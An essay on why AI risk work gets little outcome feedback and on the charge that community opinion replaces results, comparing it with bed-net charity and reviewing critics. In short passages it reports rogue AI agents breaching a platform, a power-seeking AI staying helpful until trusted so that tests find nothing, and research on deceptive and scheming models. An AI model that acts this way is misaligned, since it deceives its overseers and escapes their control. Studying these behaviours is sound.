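# Missing outcome feedback in AI risk work and the charge of community bias

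## Why AI risk work gets almost no feedback from outcomes

AI risk work is research, policy, grantmaking and career-building meant to reduce the chance of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. The scenarios range from AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks to AI systems that escape human control and, at the extreme, human extinction. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces the field back to a couple of small institutes and a handful of private donors in the 2000s. Its largest funder is now the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to the foundation's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and will likely commit over $1 billion in 2026. The next-largest funders in the mid-2026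 *AI safety funder bulletin* are Longview Philanthropy, at an expected $350 million for the year, and the OpenAI Foundation, at $250 million, though both figures are rough estimates.

Much of the money and many of the people in AI risk work come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing good that help most. Its members tend to rank causes by expected good, which is the value of success multiplied by its probability. By that measure, a tiny cut in the chance of an enormous loss can be worth more than a near-certain smaller gain. In The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, the journalist Ezra Klein says that some effective altruists pay for things that randomised trials have shown to save lives cheaply, while others worry about killer AI because anything that could end humanity puts every future generation at stake. Karnofsky has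 been involved in both kinds of work. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, and now works at the AI company Anthropic.

In a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people in the effective altruism movement, around 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and around 70% rated global health and poverty that way (Ballan, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*). Coefficient Giving funds both. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) puts Coefficient Giving's total commitment to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028. The big difference between the two kinds of spending is that people learn much less afterwards about what the AI risk work achieved.

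### From money spent to the final outcome

Outcome feedback is information about whether an action changed the result it was meant to change, received early enough to correct later actions. A fall in the death rate after a campaign is not outcome feedback by itself, because the rate might have fallen anyway. Even conclusive evidence does not count if it arrives sixty years later, too late to correct later actions.

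When a charitable project works, money buys an output, people adopt the output, adoption has an intermediate effect, and that effect changes the final outcome. GiveWell (2026) describes one grant in enough detail to trace each of these steps. In August 2025, GiveWell recommended $9.6 million for the Against Malaria Foundation to deliver 4.4 million insecticide-treated bed nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

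A charity can track its spending and output from its own records. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) lists the charity's running totals: $1.14 billion raised, 474 million nets funded and 853 million people protected (calculated at exactly 1.8 people per net). To measure adoption, surveyors visit a selection of the households that received nets and check the condition and use of each net, as the charity explains in Giving What We Can's *A spotlight on Against Malaria Foundation's Post-Distribution Survey (PDM) process*. GiveWell plans to study such surveys 9, 18 and 27 months after the Ituri campaign. Surveys after the province's 2021 campaign found net use of 72% at 18 months and 53% at 27 months.

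The intermediate effect is a drop in malaria cases, which clinics already record. In Ondo state, Nigeria, GiveWell is paying about $266,000 for staff to compile patient registers from 31 health facilities, so that it can compare cases before and after the net campaigns of 2021 and 2025. If the expected drop doesn't appear, GiveWell could stop funding nets there. This feedback is also slow. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — Additional M&E for ITN campaign in Ondo, Nigeria, 2025* (2026) states that GiveWell approved the new round before any results from the previous one had arrived.

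That leaves child deaths, which researchers have measured directly in randomised trials. Deaths stay visible outside trials as well. Lim, Fullman and colleagues (2011), in *Net Benefits*, used household surveys from many countries and found that wider net coverage went with substantially lower child mortality. But nobody will count the lives that the Ituri grant saves. GiveWell models them. It expects to reach 400,000 children under five, of whom 24% would have slept under a net anyway. It assumes 1.5 years of protection, a yearly malaria death rate of 1.1%, and nets that prevent half of those deaths:

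400,000 × 0.76 × 1.5 × 0.011 × 0.5 ≈ 2,500 deaths averted

The 24% is an estimate of what would have happened without the action (the counterfactual). Every claim of impact depends on such an estimate, even if it is unstated.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, runs on $36 million from Coefficient Giving and investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents. Outsiders can see the funding and the investigation and, at least where AI companies publish what they do, whether anyone changed their practice because of it. It is much harder to tell whether those changes reduced risk. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a 2026 post that Luc Brinkman co-wrote, treats impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness and argues that only adoption is easy to see. A project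 can have users, citations and funding while doing no good, without anyone noticing, which the post calls hidden failure.

The intermediate effect is where the field has changed most. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky describes 39 projects, many with clear goals and deliverables. One is to train an AI model to deceive people and then study how to detect the deception. That gives real feedback about present-day models, but it is harder to know whether the findings carry over to more capable ones. Karnofsky points out that an AI that wanted power might do best by staying helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of everything. Until then, tests would find no bad behaviour.

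| Link in the chain | Bed-net programme | AI safety grant |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | Visible in the accounts | Visible in the accounts |
| Output | Visible: a count of nets | Visible: papers, tools, investigations |
| Adoption | Visible: household surveys | Mostly visible, where AI companies publish their practice |
| Intermediate effect | Visible with a delay: malaria cases at clinics | Partly visible: tests on present models |
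| Final outcome | Visible in trials and mortality surveys; a modelled figure for any single grant | Not visible: a change in the chance of a catastrophe |

When people can't see an outcome, they measure a proxy, which is something observable such as a test score, a forecast's accuracy or a grantee's output. Karnofsky was already looking for a proxy in 2011, when he discussed the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety group, with the programmer and donor Jaan Tallinn. In the transcript they edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky suggests that the institute should at some point sell something, perhaps speech recognition or translation software, to test its claims of special insight. Tallinn answers that this is like requiring the cure for a terminal disease to be useful in some other area.

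Malaria net programmes also rely on proxies. They judge a distribution by how many people sleep under the nets, without waiting for a mortality study. Trials have measured how net use affects deaths, so programmes can use that number to estimate how many deaths they prevent. No one has been able to measure how any proxy in AI safety relates to the chance of a catastrophe.

### Five obstacles

Five separate things hide the final outcome, and removing one would leave the other four in place.

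Campos and Schiff point out that extinction is by definition unique and irreversible, so there may be few or no cases from which to learn what works. Malaria, by contrast, kills children every week, and those deaths provide evidence about which measures work. Nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it, though people might learn something about larger AI disasters from smaller ones.

AI risk work also lacks a comparison group. A trial of bed nets can use villages without nets to estimate what would have happened otherwise, but nobody can observe what would have happened if a given AI risk grant had gone unfunded. Campos and Schiff give the example of Alice, who gets a grant to research a question. The grant's impact is the difference between how far that line of research gets with her and how far it would have got without her, which could be close to nothing if ten other teams are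 working on the same question. Their real example is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave to OpenAI, where what happened is consistent with both the critics' and the defenders' accounts. Critics hold that the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant bought some say over safety.

Delay makes this worse, because the catastrophe a project is meant to prevent may be decades away. Tallinn conceded in 2011 that the value of safety tools was hard to assess because of an "unknown gap" before anyone would need them, and Karnofsky compared the work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Delay is probably the obstacle that has shrunk most since then, because researchers now have many systems resembling the ones they worried about, when in 2011 they had none. Wiblin compared the older situation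 to an action bouncing through a pinball machine for years before it has any real-world effect, and that comparison still applies to a good deal of policy work and career-building.

If AI risk work prevents a catastrophe, no one can see that it did, because a world that safety researchers saved looks just like a world that was never in danger. Campos and Schiff likewise point out that if disaster doesn't come, it is hard to credit any particular intervention, or even to tell whether the interventions played any part. Malaria work has a similar problem, since no one can point to a child who is alive because of a bed net. But the deaths it averts can be measured as the difference between two death rates, which isn't possible for a single catastrophe that didn't happen.

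Finally, it is uncertain whether a project will lower AI risk or raise it. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation at the centre of the field, closed one of its core programmes over serious doubts about whether it had done good or harm, given the programme's opportunities to speed up AI. Karnofsky thinks the problem is general. Wiblin asked him whether people on well-defined projects could be 60% confident of a positive effect, against 40% for a neutral or harmful one, or whether it was more like 51 to 49. "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," Karnofsky said, and he expected the figure to move towards "50+ε%", barely above even, as people noticed more considerations. For example, alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, might draw effort away from an approach that would have worked, give a false sense of security, or help some group of humans to seize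 power with AIs that reliably obey them.

People quote this remark more strongly than Karnofsky made it. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* opens by giving him a 49% chance of making things worse, which its own footnote marks as a paraphrase. He gave no such figure, and Wiblin's question had grouped neutral results with harmful ones. Karnofsky was also talking about effects on the whole long-run future. He thinks bed nets are very close to 50/50 on that scale, and that 60/40 becomes more reasonable for someone with a smaller scope. He also agreed that doubling every kind of safety work at once would probably do better than 51/49, because errors in different directions partly cancel. So his near-even odds apply to one person choosing one project, which is also the position of a grantmaker considering a single application.

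### A worked example

To see how large the gap is, suppose that 1% of children die in a year without nets and that nets cut this by 17%. The 17% comes from Cochrane's systematic review *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, which pools five trials with 200,833 participants and measures child deaths from all causes (95% confidence interval 11% to 23%). The 1% is a round number, and Cochrane's estimate of 5.6 lives saved a year per 1,000 children implies a death rate nearer 3.3%.

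Imagine a simple trial with two equal arms. Its designers accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of children they need in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with nets, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that significance level and power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.0083,

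n ≈ 7.85 × 0.01813 ÷ 0.00000289 ≈ 49,000 children per arm.

At a 3.3% death rate, about 15,000 participants per arm would be enough. Researchers who hand out nets by village need more, because children in the same village face similar risks, which the formula doesn't account for. A trial with two arms of 49,000 is large but feasible. Cochrane's five trials together had about twice as many participants.

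Now put a grant through the same formula. Its backers say that it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.99%, so p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.0999:

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.17992 ÷ 0.00000001 ≈ 141 million worlds per arm.

There is one world, and it is in the treatment arm. If the period of danger passes without a catastrophe, the evidence that the grant worked is the ratio of two probabilities, that of seeing no catastrophe if it worked and that of seeing none if it did nothing:

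0.9001 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.00011

If no catastrophe occurs, someone with 50% confidence in the grant should move to 50.003%. A catastrophe would be slightly more informative, with a likelihood ratio of 0.0999 ÷ 0.1 = 0.999, or about 1.001 to 1 against the grant, but there might be no survivors to use that evidence.

The 141 million figure is so large because the effect is tiny. If a programme halved the risk from 10% to 5%, about 430 worlds per arm would be enough. But we have only one world to observe, and there even a large effect would leave little evidence. Survival would favour "the programme halved the risk" over "it did nothing" by only 0.95 ÷ 0.9, or 1.06 to 1. Even for a programme that eliminated the risk, the ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11 to 1, which would move an undecided observer from 50% to 53%. Nearly everything that anyone can learn about such a programme therefore has to come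 from earlier in the chain.

### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about AI risk work often shift between whether the risk is real, whether a given project reduces it, and whether the cause deserves its rank among others. All three questions come up within a few lines of the 2011 conversation, in which Tallinn compared AI safety to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who was on the call and later co-founded Anthropic, questioned the risk by replying that there might not be a bomb. He also questioned the projects, adding that the actions people associate with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky then questioned the cause's rank, saying that people who understand a bomb too poorly to help should put their energy elsewhere, especially when there are other important problems.

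Missing outcome feedback is a small obstacle to judging whether the risk is real, since people can study how AI systems behave, and argue about where that leads, without waiting for a disaster. It is the greatest obstacle when judging projects, because someone can be certain of the danger and have no idea whether a particular grant helps.

AI risk's rank among causes depends on that unknown effect multiplied by a very large number of lives. Suppose the imagined grant also cost $9.6 million, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points would then save 800,000 lives in expectation, 320 times GiveWell's figure of 2,500 for Ituri, without counting future generations. If the true cut is 320 times smaller, the two grants tie, and detecting an effect of that size would take about 14 trillion worlds in each arm of a trial. If the grant raises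 the risk instead, it is much worse than nothing. Karnofsky still regards AI as probably the most important thing to work on, but he doubts that it beats other causes by orders of magnitude, citing uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms.

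## The argument that community opinion takes the place of results

A grantmaker who cannot see results still has to choose what to fund. Critics of AI risk work say the grantmaker then relies on whatever is visible, which in a small field is mostly the opinion of respected colleagues. People have made versions of this argument since at least 2012, and some of the most careful come from inside effective altruism.

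### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

By 2012 people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky had discussed with Tallinn the year before. The institute hoped to work out how to give a vastly intelligent AI goals that humans could live with, before anyone built one. Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend it.

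Most of the post disputes the institute's ideas about AI. The rest is about whether the institute was the right group to back even if those ideas were sound. Karnofsky was known as an evaluator who demanded evidence of results. Here he lacked results, and he wrote that he had to put heavy weight on his impression of the staff's competence because the institute was not repeating something that had worked before.

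One of Karnofsky's complaints about the Singularity Institute was "resistance to feedback loops". He thought that nonprofits often fail because they lack the feedback that leads to success in other fields, and that good ones work hard to create their own. The institute had set itself an enormous task, and its staff seemed to believe they had unusual insight into rational thinking. He thought people with such insight should be able to do something that impresses outsiders, and that trying would test the belief. He found that the institute had passed up chances to do this. Its strategic plan and monthly updates gave him no clear metrics for judging it, apart from basic goals like a new website and vague ones like more papers.

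He had the same worry about the institute's technical plan. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that the institute wanted to release an all-powerful AI based on an untested theory.

In place of feedback, Karnofsky saw some admirers credit the institute's best-known writer with superior rationality because the essays seemed smart, which he compared to judging someone's basketball skills from essays about basketball. When outsiders rejected the institute's arguments, its people often blamed the outsiders' reasoning instead of revising the arguments. He also suspected that the institute mostly hired and listened to people who already shared its assumptions. A group with these habits could stay wrong for a long time, because it would treat agreement as support for its view and blame disagreement on the people who disagreed.

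Karnofsky suggested two outside tests. The institute could seek more impressive endorsements or produce harmless innovations that anyone would recognise as achievements. Ideally, these innovations would sell, as he had already suggested to Tallinn.

After reading a draft, Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. In a longer public reply, Muehlhauser agreed that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them. He thought commercial products would mostly distract from the mission. He accepted that the institute should test itself wherever it could, but pointed out that nobody gets quick feedback on forecasts that look 30 years ahead. He noted that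 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford also did that kind of work and had produced peer-reviewed papers and a major award-winner.

Papers and awards partly reflect what other people think of the work. Karnofsky's endorsement test has the same weakness, since an impressive endorsement is a form of prestige. He guarded against this somewhat when the institute's supporters pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He discounted both because he had seen no public statement from either agreeing with the institute's specific views. An endorsement is evidence if the endorser has checked the argument independently, but outsiders usually can't tell whether that happened.

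The innovation test avoids this problem because a product either works or doesn't. But the test measures general ability. A team could write excellent translation software and still be wrong about which research makes AI safer.

### Kaufman on praise for the wrong theorem

*Why Global Poverty?* (Kaufman, 2015), a talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference, argued that the researchers could be wasting their time without knowing it, even if they are able and outsiders agree that they are. The talk contains one of the clearest short statements of the problem.

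Kaufman compared charity with shopping. Someone who buys a bad product can complain, go to another shop or leave a bad review. This feedback breaks down in charity because one person pays and another receives. The recipient may not know that something was supposed to arrive, and has little power to complain if it was the wrong thing. Donors can restore some of the feedback by involving recipients, giving cash or running experiments, so that, in Kaufman's words, "we only think we're helping if we're actually helping".

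Kaufman didn't see how AI safety research could meet that standard. Researchers might reason that a safe AI needs certain properties, and that proving certain theorems would help achieve them. They might then prove the theorems and win the respect of mathematicians. But if they were wrong about which mathematics was useful, they would have no way to find out. "Everything will still seem like it's going well," he said.

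The mathematicians' respect in this example is feedback about the output. It helps show whether the proof is correct and perhaps whether it is deep, but not whether the theorem makes AI safer, because mathematicians would admire a good proof either way. Since the praise is equally likely whether or not the theorem is useful, its likelihood ratio is 1, and someone who was 50% confident that the theorem was useful should still be at 50% after hearing it. Researchers and funders may become more confident anyway.

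Kaufman concluded in a talk that effective altruists who wanted to do good directly should put global poverty first. He granted that AI risk was neglected. He also wondered whether governments might be overlooking some risks that were understood well enough for people to make progress on them, but he knew of no good candidates. *On ‘Why Global Poverty?’ and Arguments from Unobservable Impacts* argued against the talk in 2016.

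Kaufman later changed his mind about much of it. In *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"*, Kaufman (2022) wrote that his criticism had mainly applied to the approach of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Singularity Institute's later name. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on practical safety problems in machine learning, came out about a year after the talk. Kaufman thought it had an enormous impact on the field, and when he interviewed one of its co-authors, he liked the emphasis on empirical feedback.

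Kaufman also found a mistake in his reasoning about causes. The talk had distinguished work that explores options or builds capacity from work that helps directly, such as handing out bed nets or detecting outbreaks. He had treated ignorance about existential risk as a reason to stay away. He now thought that reducing this ignorance was a strong candidate for exploratory work, and likely to turn up direct projects better than the best ones in global poverty. He wrote that other people had done much of this by 2022, citing a list of concrete biosecurity projects as an example. He didn't advise donors to move their money, because the good projects needed people more than money. But he thought that someone choosing a career would probably do more good in existential risk, depending on how well the work suited them.

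None of this refutes the point about theorems, which Kaufman narrowed from AI safety to one style of AI safety research. His evidence for the improvement is mixed. Experiments on AI systems give researchers feedback that proofs can't, but a paper's impact on the field means that other researchers adopted it, and his list of concrete projects came from biosecurity. The retraction is good evidence that people working on existential risk can find more checkable projects, but weaker evidence that the AI projects among them reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

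### Hoffman on borrowed credit

Kaufman was comparing causes. In 2017 Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, asked in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* why donors who had come to effective altruism for its bed nets should trust the same people about AI. He was partly criticizing Karnofsky, who was by then running Open Philanthropy.

The essay opens with a three-year-old whose parents gave her a chart for stickers she could earn through good behaviour. One morning they found her covering the whole chart with stickers, apparently expecting them to be proud. Hoffman thought effective altruism was awarding itself credit in much the same way.

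Hoffman's argument begins with GiveWell's reputation, which it earned by asking how much good a charity does per dollar and using trials to work out an answer. Those answers were predictions, and he complained that nobody had gone back to check them against what happened. He therefore described GiveWell's credibility as "a sort of loan". GiveWell measured its own impact by visits to its website and the money people gave on its advice. Both numbers rise when people trust GiveWell more, whether or not its advice is good.

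GiveWell then set up GiveWell Labs, which became Open Philanthropy, to look into areas where results were harder to check, which meant relying more on its staff's judgement. Hoffman argued that the case for giving staff this larger role rested on the attention and money they had already attracted, as if a bank had made a second loan because the first was so large. He thought the boldest step was Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which bought a board seat without funding any particular programme.

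Ordinary donors became involved through EA Funds, which the Centre for Effective Altruism had just launched. They could hand their money to an expert in one of four areas, all of whom worked for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. Hoffman described how the pitch to donors had changed. At first, donors heard that money goes a long way in poor countries, with examples they could look into. Later they heard that the people who had found those examples also knew of stranger projects, run by their friends, that were even better. By 2017 the message was to trust whomever those people trusted. Each version relied more on deference, which means adopting another person's conclusion because of who holds it, without checking the reasons.

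Hoffman compared this to a confidence game and spent several paragraphs on the fraudster Bernie Madoff. He wasn't accusing anyone of fraud, and he said that some arrangements of this kind, such as US Social Security, do no harm. He worried that a funder who stops auditing will end up with more bad projects, because they are less likely than good ones to survive an audit. He wanted organisations to keep to narrow tasks, ask for trust separately for each new venture, and give more responsibility to outsiders.

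The best reply in the comments under Hoffman's essay was about Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money. The commenter wrote that its founders could question the staff directly and evaluate most grants within about two years, in some cases against numerical predictions, so they would know how Open Philanthropy was doing before they had spent 10% of what they planned to give. The commenter compared them to restaurant customers, who first come because of the reviews and return because they liked the food. Hoffman answered that a diner can taste the food, while a donor who follows a mistaken recommendation may never find out. Hoffman is mostly right about AI grants, because after two years a donor can see whether a grantee wrote good papers and whether anyone used them, but not whether a catastrophe has become less likely.

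Another reader thought GiveWell had earned trust by publishing its reasoning. Someone can read an analysis and decide, before any results are in, that its author makes better decisions than they would. That seems right, although the same reader admitted that a community that judges recommendations by whether they sound sensible is open to groupthink. A third reader asked whether a funder that moves to projects of higher expected value should consider itself more effective. Hoffman agreed that the funder's estimate of its own effectiveness should rise somewhat. But the funder can't treat the rise as a track record, because a funder that had only become more gullible would see the same rise.

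Alexander Gordon-Brown disputed Hoffman's suggestion that Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge 10% of their income, was using global poverty to draw people towards causes its leaders privately preferred. He pointed out that the pledge had not mentioned global poverty since December 2014, and he believed that the charity promoted poverty groups because most members gave to them. These points weaken the charge of bait and switch, but they don't affect the argument about unchecked predictions.

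### Newer accounts of the field

Hoffman was writing about a few organisations, but the AI safety community had many more institutions by 2022, when Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began to study it. They looked at how its members form beliefs and spread them through web forums, careers advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, summarises their findings that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has an outsized influence on policy. Ahmed's team also saw a risk of monoculture, where everyone comes to think alike.

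Ahmed discussed the research in 2024 on an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. The team had asked people who work on alignment what they do every day and how they know they are making progress. Ahmed thought it was very hard to point to "specific wins" or to measurable signs that systems have become safer. Much of the research appears on forums without peer review, and people build on each other's posts quickly because the problem feels urgent. Ahmed wanted interviewers to ask the field's leading figures what society stands to lose, including money and careers, if they are wrong. Most interviewees seemed earnest, and Ahmed thought some of the practical work was valuable, such as marking AI-written text so that readers can recognise it.

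The complaint about wins is fair if it refers to the final outcome. It is less fair if it refers to tests on present-day models, where Karnofsky could list dozens of well-defined projects a year later. A bigger limitation is that the team studied this community in depth but not others. Physicists and biologists also rely on trust and reputation. Showing that AI safety researchers do so more, and that missing results are the reason, would require comparing these groups.

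In 2025 the online publication Transformer ran a critique of the AI safety field, Ford's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Ford discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also the field's largest funder. Ford also explains how the field became so closed. Until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. People who worried about existential risk therefore built their own training programmes, nonprofits and forums, mostly with money from donors close to effective altruism.

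Many of these people now work with, live with or date one another. Ford gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its staff have come from AI companies, Coefficient Giving and other groups in the same network. According to Ford's sources, people generally handle such conflicts of interest in good faith. The article's main concern is that when funders and researchers share the same few buildings, they may mistake agreement for truth. They are then prone to shared error, in which members of a group make the same mistake because they rely on the same sources, people or assumptions.

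Ford's main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. University researchers who study language models complained that newcomers kept reinventing existing methods. If Hendrycks is right, a few people's judgement of which questions and methods are worth pursuing set the direction for many others.

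But the same article reports that Google DeepMind had just announced it was pulling back from some of this work. At least one major employer was therefore willing to go against the prevailing opinion, which counts against the view that prestige alone decides what researchers work on. It would count more strongly if outside evidence, and not just a change of taste, had prompted the decision.

A second example concerns scheming, where an AI pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. In a 2025 paper that Ford describes, a team of researchers warned that people who study scheming could repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach language to apes 50 years ago. A small, tight-knit group of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers that claim to find scheming. They were already worried about dangerous AI, so they may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The team took the risk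 of scheming seriously and wanted stricter research for that reason.

Ford would like more outside scrutiny but acknowledges its drawbacks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the most advanced AI has changed. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, partly because overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Some of the field's reasons for avoiding peer review are weaker. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

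Even excellent peer review would not supply outcome feedback. Reviewers from other fields would be outsiders, like the mathematicians in Kaufman's example. They might catch an error that the community shares, since they don't have the same friends and assumptions, but they would still be giving an opinion.

The 2026 post on hidden failure, which Luc Brinkman co-wrote, extends the argument beyond personal ties. Its formula, adoption times effectiveness, shows how a funder who can see only adoption may choose badly. Suppose eight AI companies use a safety tool that has no effect on the risk of a serious accident, while one company uses another tool that cuts its risk by 5%. If all the companies start with the same risk, the total benefit is 8 × 0 = 0 for the popular tool and 1 × 5 = 5 for the other. A funder who counts users will renew the wrong grant. If the popular tool instead made its users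 overconfident and raised each company's risk by 1%, each new user would add to the harm, and the tool's total would be 8 × (−1) = −8.

The popular tool in the example is a hidden failure, which can happen even if nobody is cliquish or biased. In most markets, adoption is some evidence of effectiveness because customers stop buying things that don't work. But a company that uses a worthless safety tool may notice nothing wrong for years. Its decision to keep the tool then depends on tests of current models and on the beliefs of its safety staff, many of whom belong to the same community as the tool's makers.

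### What the critics would have to show

These writers do not all make the same claim. The most modest version is that people in AI risk work learn slowly because they rarely find out whether they were right. Karnofsky held this about the Singularity Institute in 2012, and Kaufman about mathematical safety research in 2015. The post on hidden failure applies it to the whole field. Establishing it would require showing that mistaken ideas last longer in AI risk work than in similar fields with better feedback. The evidence would need to include case histories of abandoned research programmes, with dates and the reasons people gave for leaving. Kaufman's retraction suggests that the speed of learning will vary by kind of work, and that people doing experiments will learn faster than people doing theory.

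Hoffman, Ahmed's team and Ford go further, arguing that people in the field rely on reputation and personal trust for many judgments that would otherwise rest on results. This doesn't necessarily follow from slow learning, because a funder with no results could still publish detailed arguments, spread its money across rival approaches or invite hostile reviewers. The evidence so far is mostly that people in the field know and fund each other, which would also be true of a small field full of capable people. A better test would be to have reviewers score the same proposals with and without the applicants' names, both in AI safety and in a field where results can be measured. If the critics are right, names should affect the scores more in AI safety.

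The boldest claim is that social influence has changed how high AI ranks among the world's problems. None of these writers quite makes the case for it. In a 2015 talk, Kaufman ranked AI risk below global poverty because nobody could observe progress on it, which is different from saying that prestige had raised its ranking. Hoffman comes closer, since he thought that trust earned through work on poverty was steering donors to other causes. But he also believed that improving the far future matters much more than any short-term gain, so he was objecting to how the movement persuaded people. On the podcast, Ahmed recommended the work of Mollie Gleiberman, who argues that effective altruism's more palatable causes draw people towards its contested beliefs about AI. That would explain how some people came to their ranking, but the ranking could still be correct.

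To prove the claim, critics would need to estimate how high the same people would have ranked AI if they had weighed the same evidence outside the community. They can't assume that social pressure always raises the ranking, because for years academic prestige pushed the other way. Karnofsky's history shows why individual cases won't settle the question. In 2012 he thought that reducing existential risk was a promising cause but that the Singularity Institute's work, if it had any effect, would make an AI catastrophe more likely. Five years later he was running a foundation whose largest grant up to that point went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit that did AI research. A critic could say that the community absorbed a sceptic, while a defender could say that he followed the evidence as AI improved. A study that tracked people's rankings before and after they joined the movement, and compared them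 with those of equally well-informed people who never joined, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

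## How missing results give opinion more weight, in a simple model

Even a rational donor would rely more on other people's opinions when there were no results. So even if critics are right that people in AI risk work lean on trust and reputation, that doesn't show that anyone is biased. A simple statistical model helps distinguish reasonable trust from trust that can mislead a whole field. The model and its numbers are illustrative and aren't based on data from real donors or grants.

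### Combining four sources

A donor wants to estimate how much good a grant would do, in some arbitrary unit. The donor starts with a prior, a guess about grants of this kind made before looking at this one. The donor then does their own analysis, averages the opinions of m judges, and looks at outcome data if there are any.

Each source can be wrong. Its error variance is the average squared size of its mistakes, and its precision is one divided by that variance. If no source leans in a known direction and their mistakes are unrelated to one another, the best estimate is an average weighted by precision:

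estimate = (p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄) ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)

Here each x is the estimate from one source, and each p is that source's precision. A source's weight is its share of the total precision.

GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) used a version of the model with two sources, a prior and an estimate. Dario Amodei worked out the formula at GiveWell's request. GiveWell gave the everyday example of choosing a restaurant, where a 4.75-star average from 200 reviews should count for more than a 5-star average from three. It was arguing with donors who took rough estimates at face value, including some who ranked charities working to prevent extinction above all others.

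Weighting by precision can shrink such estimates drastically. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and someone estimates a grant's value at X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), so an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1 and an estimate of 100 becomes about 0.01.

### What fifty opinions are worth

The judges are harder to weigh because their mistakes overlap. Let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each judge has an error variance of σ², the variance of their average is

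σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m

An average of n independent judges would have a variance of σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

n = m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 50 judges and ρ = 0.4, this is 50 ÷ 20.6, or about 2.4.

If σ² is 1, each judge's error has a shared part with a variance of 0.4 and a private part with a variance of 0.6. Averaging 50 judges cuts the private part to 0.6 ÷ 50 = 0.012 and leaves the shared part unchanged, so 97% of the remaining variance is shared. However many judges are added, together they can't be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 independent judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that low ceilings like this are typical of sources with overlapping errors. A funder would do better with ten advisers whose errors correlate at 0.1, because they are worth 5.3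 independent judges.

Researchers have measured this effect in AI models that act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and checked their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of similar accuracy. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, so using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.206 among ten AI judges, making them worth 3.51 independent votes.

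Human panels may do better. Kohli estimated that panels of human annotators had about twice as many effective votes as the AI panel. But those annotators were labelling sentences, and presumably hadn't spent years reading the same forums and working for one another, as many AI safety researchers have.

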